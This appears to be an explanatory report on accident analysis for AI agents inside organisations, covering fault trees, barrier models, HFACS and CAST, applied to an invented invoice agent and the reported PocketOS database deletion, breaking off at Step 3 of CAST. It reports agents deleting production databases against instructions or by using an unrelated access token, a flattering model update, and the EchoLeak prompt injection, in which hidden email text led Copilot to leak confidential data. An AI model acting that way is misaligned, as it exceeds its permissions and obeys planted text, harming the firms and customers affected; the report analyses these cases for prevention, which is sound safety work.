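# Accident analysis for AI agents working inside organisations

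## What an AI agent in an organisation is, and what an accident analysis looks for

Accident analysis examines how a harmful event happened in order to prevent the next one. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have practised it for decades. Its use on AI agents is new because organisations have only recently let programs built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, edit code, write to databases, send messages and move money. Some of these programs have caused losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a production database, meaning one in live use. The agent did this during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing.

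### An agent at work

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model decides which tools to call and acts on the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans a next step, takes it, observes the outcome and starts again. The study treats the loop as the test of whether something is an agent. By that test, a program that sends each invoice to a model once and files the answer is not an agent, but it would be if it could look at the answer, search a mailbox for the missing page and try again.

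A tool is anything the agent can call to read or change the world, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds its inputs, passes on its tool calls and applies checks. Reid and colleagues call the code that runs the loop the "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the code that adds tools and memory. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for both parts because they do not stay separate once an agent is running. This report uses "scaffold" for both for the same reason.

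An invented wholesaler of building supplies uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. In the morning an accounts clerk types an instruction to enter the new invoices and prepare payment for those that match an order. The scaffold combines this instruction with the system prompt (a standing text that describes the agent's role and rules) and a list of the available tools, and sends everything to the model. The model can only produce text, so instead of opening the mailbox itself, it writes a request to call the mailbox tool. The scaffold checks the request, runs it with credentials (a login and password) that the IT administrator issued, and puts the emails into the model's next input. The model then writes a request to look up an order number in the accounting database, then one to enter the invoice, and so on for perhaps sixty steps. A rule in the scaffold holds every payment over £5,000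 until the finance manager approves it. In the afternoon the bank pays the suppliers and the clerk gets a summary.

The clerk sets the task, the IT administrator grants access, the finance manager approves, and the result affects the clerk and the suppliers. The run record is the stored sequence of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this a trajectory.

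Many real deployments are about this ambitious. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that two kinds of agent were most common in mid-2026. One is the agent for staff, such as a coding assistant, whose output a person or an automatic test can check. The other is the narrow customer-facing agent that processes documents or answers queries from a handbook. Deliberately connected groups of agents were rare outside coding. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves the term "agentic AI" for such groups.

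### Incident, hazard, near miss and contributing factor

The wholesaler's agent is processing an invoice from Hartley Tiling. The supplier table also lists Hartley Timber, in the same town. The model's reasoning text describes the two entries as duplicates, the agent merges them, and the £18,000 due to the tiling firm goes to the timber firm's bank account. The finance manager has approved the payment in a batch of forty, on a screen that shows names and amounts but no account numbers.

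This is an AI incident in the OECD's sense. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Most office accidents will qualify because financial and reputational damage to an organisation counts as harm to property. The definition does not require a malfunction, and "indirectly" covers cases in which a person took the last step. The definition also includes deliberate misuse, so "accident" is used more narrowly for an incident that nobody intended.

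Perset and Aranda define a hazard by the same list of harms, except that the harm need only be a plausible outcome. They count near misses as hazards too, but it helps an analyst to separate hazards, which are conditions, from near misses, which are events. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI can learn from industrial disasters, uses "hazard" as safety engineers do, to mean a condition that can lead to a loss that has not yet happened. The invoice agent's login allowed it to merge supplier records, and this was a hazard for months before anything went wrong. A near miss is an event that could have ended in harm but did not. If the bank had refused the payment because the name and account number did not match, the same merge would have been a near miss.

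Whether a near miss counts as an incident depends on the definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers only harm that has occurred. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system that does this for AI, so the refused payment would probably not be recorded outside the wholesaler.

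The term "contributing factor" comes from aviation. Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the standard for air accident investigations, defines contributing factors as actions, omissions, events or conditions without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe. The wrong payment has at least four: the similar names, the login that permitted merging, a line in the system prompt about clearing up duplicates, and the approval screen without account numbers. None of them is obviously *the* cause or has to be anybody's fault. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, wants accident reports to stop using the word "causes" altogether. Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) explains that the paragraph under the heading "Causes" is often the only one the media read, and that it leaves the impression that a few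 easily avoided errors fully explain the accident.

The phrase "contributing factor" has another meaning on the OECD's reporting form, which can cause confusion. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) ask the reporter how the AI system relates to the incident, and the possible answers include "contributing factor", "direct cause" and "human error". The phrase there describes the part the AI system played, whereas in accident analysis anything can be a contributing factor, including the approval screen.

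### Debugging, benchmarks and blame

Debugging means finding and repairing a defect in a program. Huo and colleagues explain that, for an agent, this means finding the step in the run record that made the failure inevitable, then correcting the agent so that it does not repeat the mistake. At the wholesaler, debugging would identify the merge as that step and perhaps lead to a stricter system prompt. An accident analysis needs that finding, but it also has to explain why the agent was able to merge suppliers at all and why the approval step let the payment through.

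Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component does what its specification requires. The merge tool merged two records, the scaffold held the payment for approval, and the manager approved it, but the combination failed. Analysts therefore draw the boundary of the system widely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of a coding agent inside an AI company. The paper includes in the system the model, the developers who instruct and oversee the agent, the checks on its code, the monitoring and the company's policies.

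A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that yields a score. Kroll and colleagues class such scores as properties of a component, which are useful and even necessary but do not establish that the system around the component is safe. Suppose a model matches 99% of invoices correctly in a test. At that rate it would still make about twenty errors a year on 2,000 invoices, and whether an error costs nothing or £18,000 depends on logins and approval screens that the test did not include. Benchmarks also cover only the tasks and threats their designers thought of, so they can miss the one that leads to an accident. Kumar and colleagues write that benchmarks test whether an agent fails "under a constructed task and threat model".

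Legal blame is the hardest of the three to keep out. Annex 13, as quoted in vliegrampfaro.nl's *Objective investigation of an accident* (2020), makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. A court can stop once it has decided who pays, but an analyst who stops at "the finance manager approved it" has learned almost nothing about how to prevent the next bad payment. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people involved acted in good faith and made the best judgement they could with the information they had. The analyst can then ask why approving the batch looked reasonable given what was on the manager's screen that afternoon. Blaming the agent does not help either, because dismissal and liability, as Reid and colleagues note, do not deter it.

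In practice the two inquiries need the same material. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring agents, proposes that insurers encourage or carry out a forensic examination as part of the claims process. The examination would cover logs, inputs, tool outputs and whether human oversight was working. This could improve the evidence a good deal, but it also gives everyone involved a reason to be careful about what they hand over.

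### Why these accidents are awkward to analyse

Unlike traditional software, an agent may give different outputs for the same input, because a model produces text partly by chance. If the wholesaler runs the same invoices again, the merge may not happen. Huo and colleagues note that developers may therefore be unable to tell whether they saw a real defect, an accident of sampling or an effect of the surroundings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, therefore want incident reports to include the exact model version and the settings that govern this randomness, so that an investigator can attempt a reconstruction. Errors can also surface long after they arise. Huo and colleagues note that agents resolving software issues often take more than 40 steps, and a misunderstanding in the first may stay hidden until the last.

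The agent also both takes and gives orders. It takes them from the clerk and gives them to the accounting system, and in larger set-ups it may pass work to other agents. An analyst has to ask whether the instructions the agent received were sound and whether the commands it gave were sound. The answers can differ because of what Reid and colleagues call the specification-execution gap, the difference between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while running. "Clear up duplicates" is a sensible instruction for a clerk who knows both Hartleys, but an agent without that knowledge may interpret it differently. A further problem is that an agent receiving a request from another agent tends to treat it as already authorised.

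An agent that inherits a staff member's permissions can cause further problems. Suppose the wholesaler's IT administrator gave the agent the clerk's own login because that was quick. The clerk merged suppliers about twice a year, after a phone call. The agent could also merge suppliers, but it did not have the clerk's habit of phoning first. Because the accounting system's log shows the clerk's name beside the merge, an investigator cannot tell from that log alone whether a person or the agent did it. Ezell and colleagues cite a real case of harm from wide access, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

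Several parties hold the evidence. The model's developer knows what changed in the latest version and may have the reasoning text. The maker of the accounting tool knows how its merge function behaves. The wholesaler has the system prompt, the approval records and the staff. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single party can see every sign of harm. Some of the evidence also does not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer normally stored nothing. If the tiling firm complains after six weeks, the developer's copy may be gone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a web page the agent read may also have changed or vanished.

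EchoLeak was a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to customers, so in OECD terms this was a hazard, not an incident. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain it from public information. They could tell that the scaffold had failed to filter the malicious text, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway. These two explanations need different fixes, and choosing between them would require activity logs, reasoning text and change records that the public advisories left out.

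### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Those now available answer rather different questions:

- **Hazard analyses on paper:** what could go wrong with this arrangement of people, software and agent, before anything has? Carlucci and colleagues caution that different analysts would plausibly arrive at different hazards.
- **Tests of the methods:** do two analysts with the same material reach the same findings?
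- **Companies' accounts of single accidents:** what happened, as the organisation tells it, and what did it change afterwards?
- **On-site investigations:** why did the agent's actions, and those of the staff around it, make sense at the time? This takes access to people and internal logs.
- **Incident collections:** which sorts of failure have come to public notice? They cannot show how often agents fail, because, as Kumar and colleagues stress, nobody has a count of the runs that went well.
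- **Run records:** at which step did things go wrong? The reasoning text helps, though Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action.
- **Controlled rebuilds:** does the accident still happen, over many runs, once the suspected factor is gone?
- **Studies of oversight:** do the people who approve an agent's actions catch the errors they are there to catch?

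## Tracing a chain of causes: fault trees, barriers and human-factors categories

The oldest methods treat an accident as a sequence in which one event leads to the next. Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s represents this sequence as five falling dominoes ending in an injury, and four of the five mostly place the cause in the person. Analysts who expect such a sequence will tend to find one. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* uses this history to argue more generally that the accident model behind a method shapes its procedure and, through that, its findings.

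### Asking "why" repeatedly

Root cause analysis is a loose name for working back from a loss to the cause whose removal would have prevented it. A popular version in software companies is the Five Whys, which the carmaker Toyota made famous. For the wholesaler's £18,000 it might go like this:

1. Why did the money reach Hartley Timber? The supplier record held the timber firm's bank account.
2. Why did it hold that account? The agent had merged the two Hartleys.
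3. Why did the agent merge them? The system prompt told it to clear up duplicates, and the names and towns looked alike.
4. Why could it merge suppliers without asking anyone? It worked under the clerk's login.
5. Why the clerk's login? Setting up a narrower one would have taken the IT administrator longer.

This takes half an hour and ends at something the wholesaler can change. But if the analyst begins with "why did the finance manager approve it?", the same procedure leads to the approval screen and never reaches the login. Kitchen Soap (2012), a blog on running large websites, lists this among the method's weaknesses. The Five Whys assume that each symptom has one sufficient cause, and a second run may give a different answer. The method also relies on people's memory of a stressful event, which is often wrong about timing.

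### Fault trees

A fault tree can follow several branches of causes at once. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) set out the method for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. The analyst names one undesired event, the "top event", and writes down its immediate causes. The analyst joins these with an AND gate if all of them must occur together, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at "basic events" that need no further breakdown. According to the handbook, the analyst should take one small step at a time, because jumping ahead means missing causes. For example, a device that sends no signal may have received none, or it may be broken.

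Under another of its rules, "No Miracles", the analyst must assume that a component works normally if doing so would pass the fault along. For example, the analyst may not assume that a delete command will happen to fail.

Suppose a software firm lets a coding agent maintain its production system, and the top event is the permanent loss of the customer database. All the numbers here are invented. Three things have to happen together:

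- the agent issues a command that deletes the database, in 1 task out of 1,000;
- the engineer who approves the agent's commands misses the mistake, 1 time in 10;
- the backup cannot be restored, 1 time in 20.

An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, so the risk per task is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200,000. At 10,000 tasks a year, the firm would expect to lose its database about once every twenty years.

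A "minimal cut set" is a combination of basic events that is just enough to produce the top event. This tree has one, with three events. If the hosting company could also lose the data by itself, an OR gate would add a second cut set with only one event. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to look for such single events because they are often the weak links. Analysts usually estimate the total risk by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets.

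### Layers that fail together

The multiplication holds only if each number remains true once the other events have happened. Suppose the backup sits on the same disk as the database and the agent's command wipes the disk. The backup now fails every time, so the sum becomes 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1 = 1/10,000. The risk has risen twentyfold, and at 10,000 tasks a year the firm should expect a loss about once a year. The agent, the engineer and the backup software are all as reliable as before. A restore test on an ordinary day would still succeed 19 times out of 20, which is why such a test can reassure a firm that has no real protection against deletion. (The next section takes up a real deleted database, that of the company PocketOS.)

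The analyst can see a dependency such as a shared disk and should draw it into the tree. Others are harder to see, such as a manufacturing flaw in every copy of a part or the same maintenance mistake on each of them. Stamatelatos and colleagues call these common cause failures and give them their own branch of the tree. In their example, three redundant components each fail 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. If only 1% of failures have a cause that hits all three, that rises to one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher.

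Common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, according to *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025). No amount of redundancy can bring the total risk below the risk from the common cause, so a third or fourth identical unit often adds little. Jones recommends using components of different makes and technologies, separating them physically, and giving them independent power and control.

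This matters when one AI model checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent, especially when they share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. A checking model that catches nine in ten errors on a general test may therefore catch far fewer of those made by a related model. Human approval can have the same weakness. At the wholesaler, the similarity between the names Hartley Tiling and Hartley Timber misled the agent, and it would also make the wrong payment look normal to a tired manager. The fault tree therefore needs the share of *the agent's* errors that the approver misses, which few firms will have measured.

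The agent's own error rate is no easier to obtain. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, note that a full risk calculation multiplies the frequency of every possible bad event by its consequence and adds the results. They consider this impractical for LLM systems because nobody can list all the events and attackers adapt to the defences. They recommend fault trees without numbers, among many other qualitative methods. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, do attempt to quantify risk. They score a control by dividing the probability of catastrophe without it by the probability with it. The firm's separate backup scores 20, while the one on the deleted disk scores 1 because it does not lower the probability. These scores can be multiplied together only if the controls work roughly independently, and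 Karim and colleagues warn that overlapping controls need a joint model. Their own scores use default parameter values and are useful only for comparison.

So a fault tree for an agent is most useful as a diagram. The figure of 5 in a million is invented and can't be trusted, but drawing the tree prompts someone to ask where the backup is stored.

### Barriers with holes

James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes hazardous technologies as having many layers of defences, some engineered, some human and some procedural. Reason compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, and an accident happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

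Reason gives two sources for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. At the wholesaler, the merge and the approval would be active failures, although Reason's definition covers only people and the agent did the merge. The broad login and the poor approval screen are latent conditions. The distinction matters for prevention because an organisation can find and fix latent conditions before anything happens, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

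The picture has spread far beyond industrial safety. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who told a US government committee in 2000 that it had become the common language for complex accidents. But people do not all mean the same thing by it. In a survey on the diagram, quality and safety professionals gave an average of 2.7 correct answers out of 5 about the holes.

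### The four levels of HFACS

Shappell and Wiegmann complained in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000) that Reason's theory never defines what the holes are in everyday operations. Their system, HFACS, is a list of these holes. They built it from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military and civilian bodies. By 2000, analysts had applied it to about 1,000 military accidents. It has four levels, illustrated here with the wholesaler's wrong payment and a few added details.

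| Level | Categories | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; routine and exceptional violations | The manager approves a batch containing the wrong payment |
| Preconditions | Mental and physical state, limits of ability, poor coordination, lack of readiness for duty | Forty payments to judge late in the day; nobody told the manager that supplier records had changed |
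| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, known problems left alone, supervisors' own violations | Staff had reported an earlier wrong merge and nobody acted |
| Organisational influences | Resources, working climate, operating processes | The firm bought the agent to save staff time and wrote no rule on logins |

The system goes beyond an ordinary inquiry in its upper levels. In January 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River in Washington after the captain had repeatedly dismissed the first officer's doubts about the engine instruments. Shappell and Wiegmann ask what part the airline played in pairing a domineering captain with a junior co-pilot, which the official report did not specifically address. They apply similar reasoning to rule-breaking. A violation counts as routine when those in charge tolerate it, so an analyst who finds one has to look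 higher in the organisation for whoever is not enforcing the rule. If everyone at a firm approves agent commands unread, the analysis should not stop at the approver who missed the one that caused the accident.

### A framework for agents

The lower levels of HFACS describe problems of the human body and mind, including some an AI agent cannot have, such as lack of sleep or the effects of antihistamines. Ezell and colleagues keep the idea of a chain of causes but replace the categories with system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which are closest to the incident.

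System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. Changes to a system prompt can also cause problems. In May 2025 one such change led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

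Contextual factors belong to the particular deployment or task. The task may be vague, allow too little time or conflict with other instructions. Tools may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the job requires. Information may be missing, false or planted by an attacker. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that normally looks up a buyer's order history but gives generic advice when it reaches a limit on lookups.

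Cognitive errors fall under four functions that an agent performs in order, over and over. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add card payments to a website:

- **Observation:** it overlooks a part of the code that already does the job and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it misses that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details although a safer ready-made one exists.
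- **Action execution:** it writes the code without proper error handling.

The labels describe visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, and using them does not require assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. They are useful because they suggest different repairs. The Hartley merge would be an error of observation if the agent never retrieved the account numbers, and an error of understanding if it retrieved them but treated them as an old and a new account of the same firm. More data on the screen would help only in the first case.

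Some factors fit two categories. For example, the reward signal, the score used to train a model, is part of the system but also specifies the task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor in whichever category best helps to find a remedy.

Each category yields hypotheses, and testing them takes three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** record the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and parsing code as well as the model. Reasoning text and the model's actions can bear on all three categories, while user prompts mainly reveal contextual factors.
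- **System documentation and access** covers training methods, runtime settings and a log of changes for each version. In severe cases it extends to the scaffold's code or the model itself, so that investigators can reconstruct the event.
- **Tool information** covers a tool's version, the actions it allows, how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

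Much of this is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into an incident report from what the developer or deployer keeps for investigators. The report could include redacted logs, the model version and a basic description of the tools. The company would keep the complete logs for a default period, and longer if investigators need them. They also suggest keeping logs longer where harm is more likely or more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account.

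The paper's one worked case is EchoLeak, the prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Under system factors, it lists the scaffold's failure to block both the malicious text coming in and the confidential data going out. The contextual factor was an inbox that let an outsider send text to the agent, though little is known about which wordings trigger such a failure. Public information does not show what the cognitive error was. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, but outsiders cannot judge how good the fix is or how much risk remains without the company's internal records.

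The framework leaves out the upper two levels of HFACS, supervision and the organisation. Ezell and colleagues describe all four levels in their introduction and mention a chain that begins with organisational practices, but their full list of factors has no category for either of these two. They discuss "excessive tool access" as a problem with tools, and no factor covers who granted the access, who was supposed to review it or what pressure those people were under. No factor covers the wholesaler's finance manager either. They say the list is not exhaustive, and an analyst can fill this gap by using their categories for the agent and the HFACS levels for the people around it.

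### Whether there is a chain at all

Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". Complex systems always contain several faults, and their defences stop most of them. It takes a combination of faults to cause an accident, and the accident would not happen if any one of them were missing. Cook argues that singling one out satisfies a social need for something to blame, and that hindsight then makes that one look obvious. He also argues that repairs at the end of the chain do little to help, because the mixture of faults keeps changing, so the identical accident was already very unlikely to recur, and every added safeguard makes the system more complicated.

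Kitchen Soap extends the criticism to Reason's model, which allows for many causes but still arranges them in a line, so readers may think that plugging one hole will protect them. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* also calls it a "complex linear" model.

This criticism seems right about the Five Whys. It is less damaging to fault trees, because an AND gate represents causes that are sufficient only together. But fault trees handle feedback poorly. When two systems send signals to each other, Stamatelatos and colleagues tell the analyst to cut the loop so that neither system appears as a cause of its own failure. An agent works in a loop. It may get an error message, try a stronger command, get another error and arrive at the deletion through its own earlier attempts. The tree shows this whole sequence as a single box marked "1 in 1,000".

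A model's output varies between runs, so removing a cause may only make an accident less likely, whereas removing a link in a chain prevents it. Suppose the wholesaler runs the Hartley invoice 1,000 times and the agent merges the suppliers in 70 of those runs. The wholesaler then removes the line about duplicates, and the agent merges them in 10 of another 1,000 runs. (These figures are also invented.) The line made the merge seven times as likely, though it was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. That makes it a "contributing factor", in the aviation sense of something that makes an accident more likely, rather than a "root cause". Showing this takes many runs, which is what controlled rebuilds are for.

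Researchers on agent failures still look for a single root cause. *DCFA* (2026), a method for explaining failures in groups of agents, instructs a model to find the "single decisive root-cause event". That choice can be disputed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 88 failed runs that already had human labels and found that in 37 of them the fault had entered before the step labelled decisive.

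Analysts can still use these methods, provided they use them to collect contributing factors and not to choose a single cause. The methods are quick and take little mathematics to learn, which Gutfraind and Bier count in favour of fault trees and checklists for smaller projects. Even Kitchen Soap grants that the Five Whys can get critical thinking started.

They also lead to repairs, which Cook's argument helps to rank. A new line in the system prompt that forbids deleting one particular database guards against a repeat of the last accident. Moving the backup to separate storage helps even if the next accident is different, because it also protects against a failed disk, an intruder or an engineer's typing error.

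## Analysing failed control: the CAST method applied to a deleted database

Fault trees and barrier models look for a failed part or a gap in a defence, but some accidents involve neither. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected landing. Unfolding the legs in mid-air also produced a signal. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another of the handbook's examples, a car rental company near Seattle fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars aboard moving ferries, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

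Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out her accident model for such cases in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. People, organisations and machines have to keep a system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when their control is inadequate, whether because a part broke or for another reason.

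Leveson and Thomas also say that analysts can safely study the parts of a system separately and combine the results only if the parts work independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that can be examined one pair at a time. A coding agent works in a loop, so it fails at least the feedback condition.

### Controllers and their process models

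A controller directs a process through control actions and learns about it through feedback. Its process model is its set of assumptions about the process. Sassofia's training slides, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024), add a control algorithm, which is the procedure for choosing actions. The slides note that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong.

The wholesaler's finance manager is a controller whose control action is to approve or reject payments and whose feedback is the approval screen. The manager's process model included the assumption that each payment would go to the firm named beside it. The screen showed no account numbers, so nothing on it could correct that assumption.

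Poor feedback can make a controller look careless. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real plane dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals or more training would not have fixed the cause, which was in the software.

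Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four forms of unsafe control action. At the wholesaler they might look like this:

- The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The agent never asks the clerk whether the two Hartleys are the same firm.
- The controller gives an action that creates a hazard. The agent merges the two suppliers.
- The action comes too early, too late or out of order. The clerk phones Hartley Tiling to check the account number after the bank has paid.
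- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The IT administrator widens the agent's access for a month-end clear-up and leaves it that way for a year.

Analysts use STPA, the method named in the titles of both works, to look for such actions in a design before any accident, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to look for them after one.

### The five steps of CAST

Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, summarises Leveson's handbook on the method. The steps are:

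1. Gather the basic information: the boundary of the system, the loss, the hazards that led to it, the safety constraints that would have prevented those hazards, and the events, told without conclusions or blame.
2. Draw the control structure that existed to prevent this kind of hazard.
3. Examine each controller's part in the loss, and why its action seemed right at the time.
4. Look for flaws that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, gradual change, economic pressure or safety information that did not reach the people who needed it.
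5. Recommend changes, make someone responsible for each, and arrange to find out whether they work.

The analyst also keeps a list of unanswered questions throughout. For the third step, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record about each controller: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context, and the flaws in its process model. Henderson treats the phrases "should have", "could have" and "if only" as signs of hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that people ought to have seen it coming.

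Leveson wrote the method for physical systems, but Red Hat's *Better outage retrospectives* describes it as adaptable to software outages. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 is a good case to try it on, because the founder and the cloud provider published accounts and the coding product's documentation is public.

### Step 1: what happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The day after the accident, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a long post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Railway employee, Abdelwahab, gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

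By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required an API token, a kind of password that lets programs send Railway commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single delete command, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The production database was gone in nine seconds, along with the backups on the same volume. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway carried out the command immediately.

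The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later still did not know whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

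The reports differ on three points that affect the analysis.

Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, not strictly in a test environment. Accounts differ on whether the agent misread its task. Crane writes that it chose the deletion "entirely on its own initiative", while an AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes it as misinterpreting a routine task. A misread instruction would call for clearer wording, while an unrequested step would call for limits on what the agent can do. Crane does not quote the instruction, but Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, so an unrequested step is the better-supported explanation.

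The newest backup that PocketOS could reach was three months old. It is unclear where that copy came from, because Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly copies, all of which disappear when a customer wipes the volume. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups *look* unavailable. Newer data therefore existed all along, but PocketOS could not see it.

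Reports disagree on how much data was recovered. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported on 28 April that significant gaps remained. Techzine wrote that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, and TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* wrote that the three-month-old backup had restored the database. These reports match Crane's Saturday post and are probably based on it. Abdelwahab, however, writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane also confirmed the recovery in a later post on X, reported by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A full or nearly full recovery is more likely,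 because Crane had criticised Railway harshly in public and had little reason to flatter it.

The lasting losses were therefore a 30-hour outage, by the OECD's count, and a great deal of manual work. The two main hazards were that an agent with a staging task could change the production system, and that PocketOS could restore recent data only from copies on the volume they were meant to protect. The matching safety constraints are that work in staging must not be able to delete production data, and that a customer must be able to recover from a deletion without the provider's help.

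### Step 2: the control structure

This structure is a reconstruction from the published accounts and documentation. PocketOS has not published one.

| Controller | What it controlled, and how | Feedback available to it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's engineers | The agent, through tasks, written rules and Cursor's settings; the data, through Railway's dashboard and tokens | The agent's messages; what Railway's screens showed about tokens and backups |
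| Cursor, the coding product | Which of the agent's commands ran, through approval prompts and blocks | The text of each command |
| The agent | Files and services, through terminal commands | Error messages and command output |
| Railway | Stored data, through its rules on who could delete what and how fast | Whether a token was valid; customers' questions and complaints |

Anthropic also belongs in the structure because it trained the model and tested it before release. The public accounts contain almost nothing about its role.

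### Step 3: why each action made sense at the time

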